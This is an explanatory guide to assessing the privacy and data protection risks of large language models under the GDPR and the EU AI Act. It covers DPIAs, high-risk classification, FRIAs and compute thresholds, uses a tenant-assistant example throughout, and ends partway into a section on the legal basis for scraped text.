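# Assessing the privacy and data protection risks of large language models under the GDPR and the EU AI Act

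## The technology and the two laws

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. Chatbots, translation tools, coding assistants and office software run on such models. Much of the training text is about living people, and users add more information about themselves and others in their questions. Two European Union laws apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679) governs what organisations may do with information about people. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) governs AI as a product, including who may sell or use which systems and on what conditions. Both laws require some organisations to assess risks, and an organisation with an LLM can easily fall under both.

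### Building and running an LLM

*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) divides the life of an LLM into training, adjustment after training, and inference, when the finished model produces answers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned the report, but the views in it are the author's own.

In pre-training, the first stage, developers collect text from sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter out repetitive or poor-quality text. Software then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings get similar lists. These numbers pass through a transformer, a type of network that weighs each token against the ones before it and calculates a probability for every token that might come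 next. A loss function measures the error, usually as −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next in the text. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reduce the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

Personal data enter at the first step. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), so far a consultation version, describes the automated extraction of data from websites as large-scale processing, often without the knowledge of the people concerned. The developer keeps the collected text in readable form. Some of it also stays in the model's parameters, because the same loss function applies to grammar and to home addresses. If a web page contains somebody's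 phone number, training lowers the loss by making those digits more probable. Researchers call it memorisation when a model retains a passage closely enough to reproduce it.

A raw pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they use labelled examples of the task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers use its scores to train the LLM. A company may also fine-tune a bought-in model on its own records. This introduces personal data a second time, often from sources far less public than the web, such as support tickets, emails and case notes. Some fine-tuning methods, such as LoRA, train only a small set of parameters and leave the rest unchanged. This is useful for privacy because the company can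 often keep the small set in a separate file and delete it if the data should not have been used.

At inference, the user's text, called the prompt, goes through the same conversion into tokens and numbers. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the system picks a token, usually from among the most probable. It appends that token and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. Personal data enter the system in the prompt and leave it in the answer. They may also leave the organisation, because many companies reach the model through an interface to another company's servers. The answer can disclose something true about a person or state something false, because the procedure produces probable text without checking it against the facts. The model's parameters do not change during this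 process, so if a chatbot can refer to what a user typed a week earlier, the product around the model has stored that text.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds documents to the prompt when a user asks a question. For example, a housing association might offer its tenants an assistant for questions about rent and repairs. When a tenant asks about a leaking roof, software searches the association's files and copies the closest passages into the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer. Barberá lists RAG among the methods for improving a model after training, but for privacy it differs sharply from fine-tuning. The files stay in a database, where the association can correct a record, delete it or restrict who may search it. These steps are not straightforward for a fact that fine-tuning has spread across the model's parameters. However, if the files are badly protected, a search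 can put one tenant's medical letter into another tenant's answer.

Products also have short-term memory, which keeps track of the current conversation, and long-term memory, which stores preferences and past exchanges for later sessions. They store users' ratings and corrections of answers, and may record whether users engage with an answer or ignore it. The developer can use this feedback to refine the model, so what users type can become training data.

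An agent is a system in which the model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools such as a calendar, a database or an email account. Barberá, following the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with a workflow, in which programmers fix the order of the steps in advance. Agents were an emerging technology when Barberá wrote in early 2025 and are commonplace now. They often need access to emails, browsing history or financial accounts, so they take in more personal data. They can also disclose data through their actions, for instance by filling in a form on another company's website. An assessor can list the recipients of a workflow's data beforehand, but an agent's recipients depend on the steps it chooses while running.

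### Model and system

The model is the trained network, and the system is the product around it, including its interface, stored data and tools. The AI Act makes the same distinction: models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" (recital 97, quoted in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act). Barberá concludes that a system inherently carries more risk than a model alone. A system does have more places where data can leak, such as its logs, document store, memory and tools. But the filters, access controls and deletion schedules are also part of the system, and a bare model that anyone can download has none of them. So finding that a model reproduces some of its training text does not establish how a given product will behave, and if one product passes a test, another that uses the same model may still fail it.

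### The GDPR and the data protection impact assessment

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The text need not name the person, because a location, an online identifier or a detail of someone's economic or social identity may be enough to identify them. A note about "the tenant on the third floor who lost her job in May" can therefore be personal data. Processing means practically any operation on such data, including collection, storage, use and erasure, so every stage of an LLM's life can involve processing. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or sex life, unless one of its exceptions applies.

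The Digital Omnibus, a pending reform, would amend the GDPR. The member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. Negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come, so the 2016 definition remains the law.

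An organisation's duties under the GDPR depend on its role. A controller decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. These roles can be hard to assign when one company scrapes the web, another cleans the text and a third trains the model. The EDPB recommends assessing each organisation's role case by case.

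Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles that a controller must follow and be able to show that it follows (accountability). Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. The controller must collect data for specified purposes and not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation), and must limit the data to what the purposes require (data minimisation). It must keep the data accurate, hold them in identifiable form no longer than necessary (storage limitation) and protect them against misuse and loss (integrity and confidentiality). Several of these principles are hard to apply to LLMs. A general-purpose model has no single purpose against which to measure what is necessary. Developers benefit from more training text, which is in tension with data minimisation. Accuracy is hard to promise for text sampled from a probability distribution, and there is no obvious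 way to apply a storage period to a model's parameters.

Where processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, Article 35 obliges the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the processing starts. Article 35(7) lists four things that it must contain at the least:

1. A systematic description of the planned operations and their purposes, including the controller's legitimate interest where it relies on one. The housing association would describe which files the assistant searches, where the prompts go and how long the logs last.
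2. An assessment of necessity and proportionality in relation to those purposes. Can the assistant answer questions about repairs without reading tenants' letters?
3. An assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects, the people whom the data concern.
4. The measures that the controller plans against those risks, including safeguards, security and ways to demonstrate compliance.

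The second element is easy to overlook once people start scoring risks. If the assistant does not need medical letters, the association should leave them out, however small the chance of a leak. Barberá, whose method concentrates on risks and measures, presents it as a complement to a DPIA, not a substitute for one. The work continues after launch, because Article 35(11) requires the controller to review the processing, where necessary, at least when the risk changes. A new model version or a new tool can change the risk.

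### The AI Act as product law

Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, an overview for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the AI Act as a product safety regulation that incorporates a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR enshrines fundamental rights directly. The Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, support this description. They include terms familiar from the law on machinery and toys, such as "placing on the market", "intended purpose", "instructions for use", "CE marking" and "recall".

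A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. A company that first puts a system into service under its own name, for its own use, is a provider as well. A deployer uses a system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The Act's roles follow the product and the GDPR's follow the data, so the two sets do not line up. For the housing association's assistant they would typically fall like this:

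| Who | Under the GDPR | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the LLM | Controller for the training data | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Software firm that builds the assistant on the LLM | Processor for the tenants' data, if it only runs the service | Provider of the system |
| Housing association | Controller for the tenants' data | Deployer |
| Tenant | Data subject | Neither provider nor deployer |

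Each party's role depends on what it does. If the software firm keeps conversations to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use because the purpose is its own. The association becomes a provider if it commissions the assistant and puts it into service under its own name.

The Act sorts uses by risk. It prohibits some outright, such as certain forms of social scoring and the detection of employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, added bans concerning systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The next category, high-risk systems, includes safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and listed uses in eight sensitive areas, such as law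 enforcement and border control (Annex III). Their providers' duties include running a risk management system, governing their data, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. The AI Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Some other systems are subject to transparency requirements. For example, people must be told when they are communicating with a chatbot rather than a human. The remaining systems are still subject to some rules, although the European Commission calls them "unregulated". An estimate from the time of the original proposal put these at about 85% of AI systems. Article 4 of the AI Act requires all providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and the GDPR applies to any system that processes personal data.

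Separate rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build them into many different systems. The Commission gives large generative models as a typical example. One LLM can therefore fall under the rules for models while being used in both a low-risk writing aid and a high-risk border-control system. The most capable models may also pose systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk specific to their capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

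### Two ideas of risk

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Product law usually defines risk this way. The General Product Safety Regulation (European Union, 2026) has almost the same definition, and counts a product as safe if it presents no risk or only minimal, acceptable risks compatible with its use.

The GDPR does not define risk. Article 35 concerns high risk to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons", which the controller must judge by the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. Articles 24, 25 and 32 refer to varying likelihood and severity, so the two laws calculate risk in a similar way, but they differ in which harms an assessor must consider.

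In the medical letter example, someone who works from the product definition estimates how often the assistant will show the letter to another tenant and how bad that would be, then decides whether the result is acceptable. A GDPR assessor also makes that estimate, from the point of view of the tenant the letter concerns. But her rights are at stake even if a leak is very unlikely and never happens, because she may not know that the assistant searches her letters, she may have no practical way to get them removed, and the association may have no lawful ground for using them.

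The contrast between the two laws is only partial. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and its definition of a "serious incident" covers infringements of EU law intended to protect those rights, alongside deaths and damage to property. But Article 3 does not define "harm", so an assessor who starts from the product formula must still decide whether a loss of privacy with no further consequence counts. Under the GDPR, it does. The AI Act is broader in other respects. It covers systems that can injure someone without processing any personal data, and its concept of systemic risk covers effects at a scale that no single controller's DPIA would detect.

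### Article 2(7)

Article 2(7) of the AI Act governs how the two laws fit together. As worded in the AI Omnibus, it confirms that EU law on personal data, privacy and confidential communications applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act's rights and obligations. It also provides that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, the parallel regulation for EU institutions, or the directives on electronic communications and on data processing by law enforcement, except as Articles 4a and 59 provide. Article 4a permits the use of special categories of data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Article 59 concerns the reuse of personal data in AI regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision.

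Outside those two articles, compliance with the AI Act does not excuse a breach of the GDPR. A system can pass its conformity assessment, the check against the Act's high-risk requirements, and still lack a lawful basis for the data inside it. A writing aid in the Act's lowest risk class can still need a DPIA. However, Article 2(7) does not specify how an organisation should carry out the assessments together. The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact, as the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, noted in a joint opinion of January 2026. The final version could follow by the end of the year, according to the IAPP's *A view from Brussels* of June 2026.

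## Deciding which assessments are required

Several separate triggers determine what an organisation with an LLM must assess. Whether it needs a DPIA depends on how risky the processing is for people. The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what the system is for. Some deployers of high-risk systems, depending mostly on who they are, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which examines how their use may affect people's rights. For general-purpose models, the duties depend mainly on the computing power used in training. It makes sense to check the prohibitions first, since no assessment can make a prohibited use lawful.

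### Does Article 5 prohibit the use?

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, lists nine prohibited practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in education
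- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in public places
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Several of these have exceptions, so a use that resembles an item on the list needs a check against Article 5 itself.

Few LLM products are likely to fall under the first eight prohibitions, but an added feature can change that. For example, a call centre might want an LLM to rate how irritated or bored its staff sound. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices limit the ban on inferring emotions to inferences from biometric data, which can include a voice, so this feature is unlawful unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. A tool that judges mood from the wording of employees' emails falls outside the ban, but it may still breach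 the GDPR and would almost certainly need a DPIA.

The ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026. For material depicting adults, it covers realistic images, video and audio, unless the person depicted has explicitly consented. Under the AI Omnibus, a provider breaks the ban if it intends the system to produce such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. The recitals mention refusal training and filters on prompts and outputs as possible safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material, so accidental output is not a breach.

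A text-only assistant is unlikely to fall under this ban. A chatbot with an image generator might, and its provider should test whether ordinary users can make it undress a person in a photograph. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

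### Does the processing need a DPIA?

A controller owes a DPIA for high-risk processing, of which Article 35(3) of the GDPR names three cases in particular:

1. Systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, as a basis for decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.
2. Large-scale processing of special categories of data, or of data on criminal convictions and offences.
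3. Large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

The first case also covers decisions that people make based on an automated evaluation, such as when a manager rejects applicants because an LLM ranked them low.

Other processing can be high-risk too. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the EDPB, published *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment*, which the EDPB later endorsed. They contain nine criteria, shown here with examples from LLM products:

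| Criterion | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Ranking tenants by how likely they are to pay late |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Rejecting benefit claims without human review |
| Systematic monitoring | Reading all staff messages for signs of misconduct |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Medical letters or private emails in prompts |
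| Large scale | Training on web text, or a chatbot with many thousands of users |
| Matching or combining datasets | Joining chat logs to purchase histories in a way customers would not expect |
| Vulnerable people | A tutor for children, or a tool that assesses employees |
| Innovative technology | Giving an agent access to customers' accounts |
| Preventing people from exercising a right or using a service or contract | Screening people before offering them a loan |

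As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two criteria needs a DPIA, though one criterion can be enough. A controller may conclude that processing that meets two or more is not high-risk, but it should then record its reasons and the views of its data protection officer. The Working Party recommended doing a DPIA in cases of doubt.

Under this rule, LLMs very often require a DPIA. If the technology counts as innovative, meeting any one of the other eight criteria is enough to reach the threshold of two. The Working Party was concerned that the personal and social consequences of a new technology may be unknown. A controller could argue that chatbots are hardly new in 2026, but that concern still applies more to agents and newly released models than to a simple translation tool. "Large scale" is also open to argument, because the guidelines list factors such as the number of people and the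 duration, but no numerical threshold. A controller therefore needs a better reason to skip the DPIA than a low count of criteria.

National lists can determine whether a DPIA is required. Article 35(4) requires each data protection authority to publish a list of processing that needs a DPIA, and Article 35(5) allows it to publish a list of processing that does not. The German authorities' joint list for the private sector (2018) includes using AI to process personal data to steer interaction with the people concerned, with AI-based customer support as the example. A company that offers the same chatbot in several countries has to check each country's list, at least until the pending GDPR reform is settled.

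### Is the system high-risk under the AI Act?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe Article 6's two routes to high-risk status. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the laws in Annex I, and that product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. An LLM inside a medical device could meet both conditions. Under the AI Omnibus, a system used only for convenience, user assistance or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

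Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III and matters far more for LLMs. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarises the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Annex III lists particular uses within these areas, so a system is not high-risk merely because it is used in one of them. For example, the annex lists filtering job applications but not correcting the spelling in a job advertisement. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

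Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a law firm's briefing, calls it a "filter mechanism". The system must not pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured text into structured data
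- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as polishing the language of a finished document
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating files

Many of these are typical LLM tasks, but a provider loses the exemption whenever the system profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or economic situation. Software that puts every CV into the same layout can qualify for the exemption, but software that ranks CVs cannot, even if a recruiter reads every one afterwards. Summaries are harder to classify because an LLM may restate the CV ("six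 years as a nurse, two employers") or evaluate the person ("experienced but probably restless"). A provider that relies on the exemption should therefore restrict what the system may write and check its output.

A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The AI Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties. A deployer buying a recruitment tool that the provider considers exempt would benefit from asking for the documented reasoning.

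Official guidance on these questions is still provisional. The Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026, although the guidelines were due by 2 February (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). It then extended the consultation to 23 July and undertook to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to a vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026). No final version appears to have been published by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, as the Commission notes in the draft, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Supervisors will probably still start from them, so a provider that departs from the draft should record its reasons.

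### Must the deployer carry out a FRIA?

Not every high-risk system requires a FRIA. Under Article 27(1), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, public bodies and private entities that provide public services must carry out a FRIA for any Annex III system except those in critical infrastructure. Other deployers must carry one out only for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, or that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance. Systems that are high-risk only through the product route need no FRIA.

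It is unclear exactly who counts as "private entities providing public services". Recital 96 of the AI Act gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as example areas, so a private housing association may count as one. Its assistant for rent and repairs still needs no FRIA, because it is not high-risk. The association would need one if it used an LLM on a public authority's behalf to decide who qualifies for housing assistance.

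The duty applies before the first use, and the deployer must update the information when it changes. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, presents a draft questionnaire and a notice explaining which deployers the duty covers. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, so it may become clearer who belongs to the first group.

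### Is the organisation the provider of a general-purpose model?

An organisation that only uses somebody else's LLM, through an interface or as part of a product, is not the model's provider. For organisations that train their own, the Commission suggested in its July 2025 guidelines that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is indicative, and a model above it can still fall outside the definition if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks.

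Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will reach it, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

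A common approximation gives the scale of these numbers. Training a transformer takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

This model is above the first threshold and far below the second. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so the presumption of systemic risk would apply.

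Computing power is a rough indicator of what a model can do, but not of how much it may reveal about people. A small model that a hospital trains on patient letters can be well below both thresholds and still need a DPIA.

### Has a change turned the organisation into a provider?

A company may answer all these questions as a deployer and then change its role by changing the product. Under Article 25(1), it becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

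1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. A substantial modification is one that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

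The third is the easiest to do by accident with an LLM, because a new instruction may be enough to change the system's purpose. Suppose a company buys a general office assistant, and its personnel department writes a standing instruction to score every job applicant from one to ten. The company has arguably turned the assistant into a recruitment system and taken on the provider's duties. The case is less clear if one manager improvises a single prompt. Either way, the company needs an internal rule on who may use the assistant for what.

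The original supplier then ceases to be the provider of that system. Article 25(2), as amended by the AI Omnibus, requires it to give the new provider technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the supplier owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores such a clause can take on a provider's duties without getting the documents it needs to fulfil them.

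Modifying a general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it, can also make a company the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. The company's duties as a model provider cover only the modification.

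### When the duties apply

The duty to carry out a DPIA has applied since 25 May 2018. Some of the AI Act's dates have changed, and guides written before July 2026 often give the old ones. For example, CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 for the FRIA, which was correct at the time. The changed dates below come from the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union.

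| Applies from | Rules | Date before the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions; AI literacy | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to an AI; fines for model providers | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) |
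| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Same |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including the FRIA | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | Same |

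High-risk systems already on the market before their date in the table are also exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. The date of the first sale applies to every unit of the same type and model, so a bank that buys a credit-scoring product in 2028 may owe no FRIA if the vendor first sold it in 2027. It is unclear how long an LLM product would keep this exemption, because vendors often replace the underlying model. Recital 177 of the AI Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, and whether a new model version qualifies will depend on how much it changes the system's behaviour and on what the vendor planned for.

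### Four cases

The following table applies the questions to four organisations, assuming that the high-risk rules are already in force and that no concession for older systems applies. None of the four uses is prohibited.

| Case | DPIA | High-risk system | FRIA | Provider of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with a customer chatbot | Usually | No | No | No |
| Private employer ranking CVs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
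| Bank scoring loan applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company fine-tuning an open-weight model | Depends on the data | Depends on the use | Depends on the use and the deployer | Rarely |

The shop's chatbot answers questions about orders and returns, a use that Annex III of the AI Act does not list. Under the GDPR, a busy shop easily meets two criteria, large scale and innovative technology, and a third if it combines conversations with purchase histories in unexpected ways. Germany's national list points to a DPIA anyway. The answer under the AI Act would change if the shop used the chatbot to assess whether customers can afford to pay in instalments, because Annex III covers assessments of creditworthiness.

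The employer cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3), because ranking applicants is both a listed use and profiling. The ranking also counts as an evaluation under the GDPR, and it affects people who have little power to object. However, the employer does not have to carry out a FRIA, because it provides no public service and recruitment is not one of the two financial uses. A city council using the same software would have to carry one out. Applicants face much the same risks in both cases, so the lack of a FRIA requirement does not mean that a private employer's system is safer.

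The bank is a private company too, but credit scoring brings it under Article 27. It also needs a DPIA under Article 35(3), because the score feeds into loan decisions. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. If the same bank uses an LLM to detect fraud, the high-risk category for creditworthiness does not apply, because Annex III excludes fraud detection from it. The bank would still need a DPIA, because it would be evaluating the behaviour of large numbers of customers from their financial data.

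The company in the last case downloads the model with 8 billion parameters from the earlier calculation and fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of support tickets. This takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold for becoming a model provider is a third of the original training compute, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which is 100,000 times as much, so the company does not become one. But the tickets may contain names, addresses and complaints about illness, and the model may memorise some of these details regardless of how much computing power the company uses. The company has to decide whether it needs a DPIA based on the content and scale of the tickets, and whether the high-risk duties apply based on the finished system's intended purpose.

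A system can also be high-risk under the AI Act without requiring a DPIA. For example, a water company might use an LLM as a safety component that responds to sensor alarms in its supply network. This use is high-risk under Annex III, but it requires no DPIA if the system processes no personal data. It requires no FRIA either, because Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure. When a high-risk system does process personal data, the GDPR usually requires a DPIA, and the French data protection authority, the CNIL, presumes in its guidance on AI that one is necessary. Even so, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines the two assessments, has a separate step for establishing whether each one is required.

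## Describing the processing and checking that it is lawful

A DPIA begins with a description of the processing and a check that it is necessary and proportionate. The 2017 guidelines on DPIAs treat the legal basis as part of that check. Both tasks come before scoring risks, because an organisation cannot score the risk of a leak from a data store it has not listed, and security measures cannot make up for a missing legal basis.

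### Drawing the data flow

A practical way to draw the data flow is to follow one realistic message and note at each step which data arrive, whom they concern, who can read them, why, and for how long. Suppose a tenant writes to the housing association's assistant: "The roof over my son's bed is leaking and he has asthma." The sentence contains health data about a child who has never used the assistant. If the association reaches the LLM through another company's interface, the route might look like this:

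| Step | What happens to the sentence | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Arrives together with the tenant's login | Association, software firm |
| Input filter | Software checks it for abuse and may mask health details | Whoever runs the filter |
| Document search | Software adds earlier letters about the flat | Association, software firm |
| Model | Generates an answer from the sentence and the letters | LLM developer |
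| Output filter | Software checks the answer before the tenant sees it | Whoever runs the filter |
| Logs | Prompt and answer remain for error checking | Possibly all three companies |

Filters and logs are easy to leave off such a map. Barberá notes that a filter may be a simple script or another LLM. If a fourth company runs that LLM, the privacy filter sends information about the boy's asthma to one more recipient.

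Barberá distinguishes four ways of using an LLM, each of which needs a different map of the processing. With a hosted service, the model runs on the supplier's servers, where the customer cannot observe the processing, so the customer has to base the map on the contract and the supplier's documentation. The DPIA should record how long the supplier keeps prompts, whether it trains on them, which subcontractors it uses and in which countries they operate.

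An organisation that uses an off-the-shelf model obtains it already trained and runs it on its own computers or in a cloud of its choice. The prompts can stay in-house, but the organisation often does not know what text the model was trained on. It also depends on the original developer to fix faults in the model.

The map for a self-developed model has to start much earlier, with the collection of the training text, and continue through cleaning, training, validation and fine-tuning before the first user input. Validation should have its own entry, because developers may test a model on real customer records that they kept out of the training set. The map should end with retirement, when somebody has to delete the datasets, old model versions and backups.

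An agent adds outside applications to the processing. In Barberá's example, a user asks for a flight and a hotel in Amsterdam. The agent sends travel dates and preferences to two booking systems, combines their replies and presents the options. Each call to a tool can transmit more than the tool needs, for instance the whole conversation instead of two dates. Since the agent chooses its steps while running, the assessor should list the tools the agent may call and the most data each may receive. If nobody can draw up this list, the agent's permissions are probably too wide.

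### Allocating the roles

The next table draws on Barberá's allocation of roles, which depends on the facts of each case. The last column follows the AI Act's definitions more closely than her report does, because she often uses "deployer" for an organisation that builds on a model.

| Way of using an LLM | Controller for the use | When a supplier is a controller too | Roles under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
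| Hosted service | Customer organisation | It keeps prompts for training or its own analysis | Supplier is provider; customer is deployer, or provider of a new system it builds |
| Off-the-shelf model | Organisation that runs it | It keeps usage data for debugging or monitoring | Developer is provider of the model; organisation is provider of the system it builds |
| Self-developed model | The organisation, which is also controller for the training | No separate model supplier | Provider, and deployer if it uses the system itself |
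| Agent | Organisation that sets the tasks and connects the tools | A model or tool supplier reuses the interactions | Depends on who built the agent; one organisation is often both |

Companies that host a model or run a tool strictly on the controller's instructions are processors.

Roles are hardest to assign for a hosted service. Barberá doubts that the supplier can be only a processor, because it owns the model, and suggests that joint controllership may fit better. But the GDPR assigns roles separately for each processing operation, and a company can own a system while using it only on someone else's behalf. A supplier that answers prompts, deletes them after a short period and never trains on them has a good claim to be a processor. If its terms allow training on those prompts, it is a controller for that training.

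It therefore helps to assign roles to each line of the map rather than to each company. These roles determine the paperwork, since Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract with a processor and Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree on who does what. In data collection, a developer that hires a company to scrape the web is typically the controller, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, based on the EDPB's short summary of its draft guidelines.

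### A legal basis for each use

Article 6 of the GDPR offers six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, vital interests, a public task and legitimate interests. Different lines of the map can need different bases. The housing association can probably handle repair requests under the tenancy contract. That basis does not automatically cover searching ten years of letters, because the association can make repairs without them. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when performing their tasks, so a city council using the same assistant would normally rely on its public task.

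Training a chatbot on users' data is a separate purpose from answering their questions. In April 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to rely on consent or legitimate interest, rather than its contract with users, as the legal basis for training on their data. The reasoning applies well beyond OpenAI, since a chatbot can answer a question without anyone later training on the conversation. An organisation that wants to fine-tune a model on old support tickets must check under Article 6(4) whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, unless it has consent or a specific law to rely on. Compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards.

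### Legitimate interest and scraped text

Consent is rarely workable for text scraped from the web. The developer has no relationship with the people concerned, and publishing something online is not consent to its reuse, as Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* explains. Private developers therefore usually rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f).

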